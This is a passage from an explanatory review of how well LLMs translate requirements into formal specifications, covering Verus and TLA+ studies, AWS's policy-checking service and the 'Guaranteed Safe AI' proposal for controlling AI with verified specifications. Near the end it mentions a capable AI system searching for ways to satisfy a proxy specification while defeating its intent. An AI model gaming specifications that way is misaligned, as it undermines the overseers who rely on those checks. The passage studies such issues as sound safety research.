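TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, tries to get the correct outputs from the user with few questions. An LLM writes several candidate programs, and TiCoder looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask the user whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. Answering no rules out every candidate that keeps repeats.

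In a study with 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged AI-written code 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. They also reported less mental effort with TiCoder. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. Because TiCoder's questions are meant to distinguish between candidate programs, they may not reveal a misreading that all the candidates share.

### Contracts that pass the verifier

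LLMs now often write both a contract and the proof that a program meets it, and developers of such systems commonly count a verified program as a success. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined how meaningful this measure of success is, using 13,716 outputs for 762 tasks in Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. The outputs came from GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek-Chat and DeepSeek-Reasoner.

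In one task, the program had to return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The LLM's contract required the result to have the right length but did not require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1,2] and [3], the contract would allow [9]. The verifier accepted the contract because the program was correct and therefore met the weaker requirement.

Verus accepted about half of the outputs. Wang, Jiang and colleagues put 7,081 of these through three checks. They looked for contracts that ruled out nothing, tested the contracts on correct and incorrect cases, and tried to prove each one equivalent to a reference contract. Only 42.3% passed all three. Some of the other 57.7% may still be correct, because more than half of them failed only the equivalence check, and a failed proof doesn't show that two contracts differ. The researchers also reviewed 61 suspicious reference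 contracts and found likely defects in 36.

They also measured what the tests could miss by changing good contracts in known ways. The tests caught 334 of 415 weakened postconditions but none of the 72 strengthened ones. A strengthened postcondition might require the output to be in an order the user never asked for. The correct outputs in the tests came from running an existing program, so if that program happens to produce that order, they all meet the extra requirement and the tests can't catch it.

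### When the program is wrong

A specification is most valuable when the program has a bug, because a faithful specification will then make verification fail. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs 903 faulty C programs that people had submitted to programming contests, each with the contest's description of the task. They did not tell the LLMs that the programs were faulty. With extended reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro wrote a faithful specification for only 24% to 26% of the programs.

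The true rate may be higher, especially for GPT-5.5. The researchers classified specifications by running tests. They could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's 727 well-formed specifications and counted all of these as failures. The unclassified specifications tended to be more complex.

The most dangerous cases, in which the verifier passed a faulty program, were rarer. This happened with 33 programs checked against GPT-5.5's specifications. For 27 of them, GPT-5.5 had specified what the faulty code did instead of what the task required. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, the verifier passed 83 faulty programs, and the model had made the same mistake for 48 of them.

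An experiment with correct programs shows why pass rates can encourage this. One task was to count the cells in a diamond shape that grows by one layer at a time, and the program returned 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 used the same formula as the specification, and the verifier passed it immediately. Given the task description as well, it defined the count layer by layer. This definition was closer to the task description, but the verifier could not prove that the formula matched it. Across all 500 programs, GPT-5.5's specifications passed 36.6% of the time when it was given only the code and 25.2% when it was given both. A developer who chose the method with the higher pass rate would therefore choose the one that leaves out the task description.

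### Whole systems in TLA+

The lowest scores come from TLA+, a language that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use to specify systems in which many computers work together. A TLA+ specification describes a whole system, including its starting states and every step it can take. A program called a model checker then explores every state the system can reach and tests whether certain properties hold.

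*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) reports a best pass rate of 8.6%, which is the average for 25 open-weight models under one style of prompt (56 passes in 650 runs). The best of those models, the small DeepSeek r1:8b, passed on 14 of the 26 test specifications. GPT-5, which the researchers tested only with a different style of prompt, passed on 7 of 26. The open-weight models never passed under the other three styles, but many of those failures were set-up problems, such as files that the model checker could not find.

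*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, shows how far the score depends on the grading. It tested six models on 100 specifications. Claude Opus 4.5 passed on 16%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 10% and GPT-5 on 4%, while none of the three open-weight models passed on more than 1%. The most common failure was a mismatch with the model checker's settings file, which had little to do with understanding the system. The file refers to parts of the specification by name, and the LLMs could not see it. For a simple clock, one model called its main formula `Spec` where the file expected `HC`, and also added a constant that the file did not mention. When the researchers supplied the expected names, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose to 26%.

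Other grading rules lowered the scores. Pooled over Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the rates were:

| What counts as correct | Rate |
|---|---|
| Passes the model checker, with the expected names supplied | 18.7% |
| Passes the model checker | 10.0% |
| Also reaches more than one state and satisfies a property about behaviour | 4.0% |
| Passes, and a further test shows that the checked property matters | 1.7% |

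The 1.7% is a lower bound, because the further test did not apply to 12 of the 30 specifications that had passed, and the researchers counted those as failures. Even a pass under the strictest rule doesn't prove that the specification matches the English description.

These differences in grading make it risky to compare the 83% for textbook mathematics with the 42% for Rust contracts or the 16% for TLA+. The 83% is the share of all statements that an LLM judge accepted. The 42% counts only contracts that had already passed the verifier, and would be about 22% of everything the LLMs wrote. The tasks also differ. A textbook theorem is usually a sentence or two, while a TLA+ specification can run to hundreds of lines. Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues report that only a few hundred TLA+ files were publicly available for LLMs to learn from.

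The models also differ in age. GPT-5.2 alone had 21% of its textbook translations accepted, much closer to the software scores than to the 83% its successors achieved. None of these software studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from software being harder to specify and how much from the models being older.

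## Guarantees that depend on the translation, from company policies to AI safety

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Automated Reasoning checks, a service that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. An airline might use it to catch a chatbot promising a refund that the policy rules out. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how AWS built the service and how often it makes mistakes.

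### From a policy document to a verdict

An LLM reads the policy in pieces and writes variables and logical rules for each piece. If a park charges 75% of its regular fee in the low season, the rule is:

```
(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))
```

Each operator, including the "if … then" arrow, comes before the things it applies to. People can edit the rules, read them in English generated from fixed templates, and write test questions with the verdicts they expect.

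When the chatbot answers a question, three LLMs separately translate the answer into premises and a conclusion, using the policy's variables. A solver compares the translations, and by default the service reports an ambiguity unless all three agree. When they agree, the service labels the answer "valid" only if the conclusion follows from the rules and the premises.

In An and colleagues' example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit the park in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The regular fee is $50. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can also buy $1 credits at $3 for five and use them to cover up to half the fee. Using credits caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense".

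| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.13 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.13 |
| What the visitor spends | $32.50 | $32.13 ($9 on credits, the rest in cash) |
| With tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The visitor can get in by using credits, so the service does not confirm the chatbot's "no". Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 both judged the "no" correct.

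This verdict assumes that "final expense" means the money the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the $38.13 fee instead, the visitor would need $35.94 even with credits, and the chatbot would be right. Only someone who knows how the park charges tax can tell which reading is correct.

A confirmed answer can also contain details that the service did not check. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The service might confirm this if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake.

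### What the 99% measures

AWS's launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) also advertised up to 99% accuracy. Neither announcement names a dataset.

An and colleagues do define their figure. They report that the service "exceeds 99% soundness", where soundness is 1 minus the number of wrong approvals divided by the number of all decisions. (This is a third meaning of "sound", different from both of those in the software papers.)

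They started with ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents with human-written answers, and made faulty answers by removing, reversing or mixing up conditions. The result was 563 answers, 377 of them correct. The service checked each answer three times, using unedited rules.

| | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| All other answers | 10 | 548 |

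Soundness is therefore 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%, but a checker that never confirmed anything would score 100%. The service left 85% of the correct answers unconfirmed, and its ordinary accuracy was 42.4%.

Of the 179 confirmed answers in this test, 10 were wrong, or about 1 in 18. A customer reading a confirmed answer would want to know this rate. It would probably be lower for a chatbot that made fewer mistakes than this test set contains. An and colleagues chose their measure because companies wanted to know how likely any given request was to get a wrong approval. They also point out that an unconfirmed answer can go back to the chatbot for revision or on to a person.

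Requiring three translations to agree helped less than one would expect from the soundness figure. With a single translation, the service confirmed 317 correct answers and 27 wrong ones. Requiring agreement cut the wrong confirmations to 10 but also reduced the correct ones, so the share of confirmations that were wrong fell only from 7.8% to 5.6%.

Having people edit the rules looks more promising. An and colleagues spent several hours correcting the rules for Ryanair's refund policy. The share of correct answers that the service confirmed rose from 25% to 45%, and wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0. This test had only 62 questions, and the editors had used some of them while correcting the rules.

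They found that one rule was too strong. It denied a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, because the LLM had missed exceptions elsewhere in the document, such as the one for passengers whom the airline had refused to board. The policy itself was also ambiguous. It offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether passengers who still took the flight qualify, and only the airline can settle that.

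AWS has since automated some of the editing. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (AWS, 2026) describes one tool that changes the rules to pass the customer's tests and another that rewrites variable descriptions so that translations disagree less often. The second tool should increase the number of confirmed answers, but translations can agree more often without being more faithful.

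### When most translations are wrong

*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), also from AWS, gives an example in which the most common translation was wrong. An LLM produced ten translations of a rule that required logging for all "methods", the kinds of request that a web service accepts. The largest group of equivalent translations, four of the ten, accepted a service with no methods set up. Three others required at least one method. AWS treats a service with no logging set up as a violation, so the largest group was too weak.

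Their alternative is to arrange the translations by strength. They illustrate it with the statement "all requests to the payment service must be authenticated", for which an LLM might produce four candidates:

| Candidate | What every request must have |
|---|---|
| A | A certificate that identifies the client, and a signed token that authorizes payments |
| B | The certificate, and an approved network address |
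| C | The certificate |
| D | Any valid credential |

A solver can work out from the formulas alone that A implies C, B implies C, and C implies D. An LLM then receives the statement and some background about the service. It starts from the strongest candidates and decides, one step at a time, whether a weaker one would still do. It judges only the extra cases that the weaker candidate would let in. The step from A to C is acceptable if:

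```
(C ∧ ¬A) ∧ background ⊨ statement
```

In words, every situation that satisfies C but not A, and that fits the background, must still satisfy the statement.

Suppose the service takes card payments on an open network, under an industry standard that requires proof of authorization. The method eliminates B because no list of approved addresses could cover all legitimate customers. Moving from A to C would allow requests without the token, so the LLM rejects that step and the method returns A. On a trusted internal network with no such standard, the search continues to D. A majority vote ignores the background, so it would pick the same candidate in both cases.

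Acar and Goldweber don't require the chosen formula to be exactly faithful. A rule that the payment provider enforces may be too strong but not too weak. The reverse is true of an assumption that a customer relies on, because if it is too strong, the customer may be counting on protection that does not exist.

For example, suppose the background requires two independent layers of protection. The provider can enforce either a certificate and a token or a certificate and an approved address. The customer can't assume that requests carry a token, because the provider may have chosen the second option. Acar and Goldweber let the customer assume a certificate, but this is questionable, since a token and an approved address would also make two layers. They proved in Lean that the method never selects a rule that is too weak or an assumption that claims too much, provided that the LLM never wrongly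 accepts a step. The example shows that the LLM could easily make this mistake.

They tested the method on 64 rules for AWS configurations. For 44 of them, all the candidates were equivalent, so there was nothing to choose between. An expert judged the selections for the other 20:

| How the formula was chosen | Matched the expert's | Too strong | Too weak | Nothing chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
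| Step by step, in order of strength | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| An LLM picks the most consistent candidate | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| An LLM judges each candidate as a whole | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The first and last rows used the same LLM, Claude Opus 4.6, so the improvement came from asking it about smaller differences.

A larger test of 152 statements, many of them altered versions of the original rules, found at least 3 selections that were too weak. Two of these accepted the setting "enabled" where AWS recognizes only "ENABLED", so a storage connection could remain unencrypted. For 10 other statements, no candidate was strong enough, but the software returned one anyway. Acar and Goldweber count those 10 as abstentions, which gives a safety rate of 98%. The rate drops to 91% if they are counted as failures. The true rates may be lower because people inspected only the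 selections that an LLM had flagged.

It is also easy to avoid weak rules if overly strict ones aren't penalized. Requiring all the candidates at once would have passed the solver's check on all 152 statements. Like Amazon's soundness figure, the safety rate means little unless we also know how many acceptable things the method rejects.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using formal specifications to control AI systems whose mistakes could be catastrophic. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier must then prove that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or put a limit on the probability that it does not. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover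 how other vehicles and pedestrians may move, and the specification would forbid collisions.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to write much of the first two parts, the model and the specification. They doubt that people could write an accurate model of something as complex as an economy by hand, so LLMs might write it as a program that represents uncertain events. They also suggest that AI could draft specifications, criticize them and find cases where two drafts give different results.

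"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible approaches by how much safety each would provide if it worked. In one of the stronger options for world models, human experts audit the whole model. In a comparable option for specifications, AI writes the parts and people audit every one. Nobody would need to read the proofs, because a program of a few hundred lines could check them. People would focus on the model and the specification, where errors are hard to spot, as the LLM-written planning files showed.

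One of their ideas for training a translator is to count a formal statement as correct if a prover proves it and it helps to prove other statements, as the original does in the informal text. This idea deserves caution. A proof alone is weak evidence that the translation is correct, as the example of odd numbers and primes showed. Usefulness in other proofs is a better test for a theorem that many others depend on, but a safety specification written for one power station has no such set of results depending on it.

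Acar and Goldweber's two standards fit this proposal well. A safety specification is a rule to enforce, so it can be stronger than necessary, whereas a world model is an assumption, so it should be too weak rather than too strong. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend something similar for human behaviour. The model can list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe in every case. However, a car that has to allow for every possible movement of every pedestrian may never be able to drive.

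They also want the guarantee to account for the chance that the world model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps implies that the system stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, this lower bound is 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000. They therefore suggest approving systems for limited periods, watching for signs that the model is wrong, and keeping a simpler backup system ready to take over.

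Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, offered £59 million over four years for work on this approach, with systems such as the electricity grid as test cases. Atlas Computing, a nonprofit founded in October 2023 with nearly $1 million and no ARIA funding, planned AI tools for the same approach. The tools would help people write specifications from ordinary language or old code, and then generate programs with proofs. Users could examine the specifications with software that does not rely on machine learning. Atlas also proposed a competition in predicting toxicity, as a step towards a specification language for biochemistry. Its founding announcement contained no results, so it offers no evidence about how many errors such tools would catch.

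### Can anyone write the world model?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which would be very hard to get.

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, disagrees about physics. He thinks the known laws cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers already have formal models and design rules based on them. He also stresses that the aim is to design new systems that people can verify, rather than to verify existing ones.

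This is a good reply for a chip or a lock, where engineers control most of what matters, but it doesn't solve the problem of starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone can't supply, and they would infer those facts from data.

They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But the system's knowledge might be stored in a neural network that nobody can audit. And a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might try, while causing harm takes only one plan that works.

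Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a different objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A proof relative to a world model has "just moved" the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and outside experts can challenge them. Someone must still check the model against reality, but explicit assumptions may make that easier.

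The two sides also disagree about machines that make DNA. Omohundro and Max Tegmark proposed that such machines should produce only DNA that comes with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that a sequence is harmless to humans, and compared it to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that they meant something much simpler, in which a safety board would approve a list of sequences and the machine would provably refuse anything else.

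That answer works for the simpler proposal. Checking a sequence against a list is easy to specify, and refusing a harmless sequence that isn't on the list is an acceptable error for such a rule. The proof would not show that the listed sequences are safe, so the board would still have to judge that. The objection still applies to one of the examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, an AI system that would verify whether any given sequence has a low enough risk of harmful uses.

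### Mistranslated, or never stated

People know what they want from the approved list and can say it in a sentence. An LLM might still get the formula wrong, for instance by checking only the first part of each sequence. Better LLMs, tests and expert review can all reduce such errors. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with properties this easy to state, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials.

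They contrast this with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. Even a perfect translator could not resolve those cases, because the original sentence does not settle them. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour has theoretical as well as practical limits. One of Young's results is that even simple forms of checking meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. But solvers routinely handle large problems of this type, so the result does not rule out any particular specification.

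A developer could replace "harmful" with something easier to define, such as a list of forbidden topics. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a substitute may match people's judgement in normal use but fail when a capable AI system searches for ways to satisfy it. They expect AI to make good specifications easier to write. An LLM could, for example, find advice that is harmful under one definition but not another, but people would still have to choose between the definitions.
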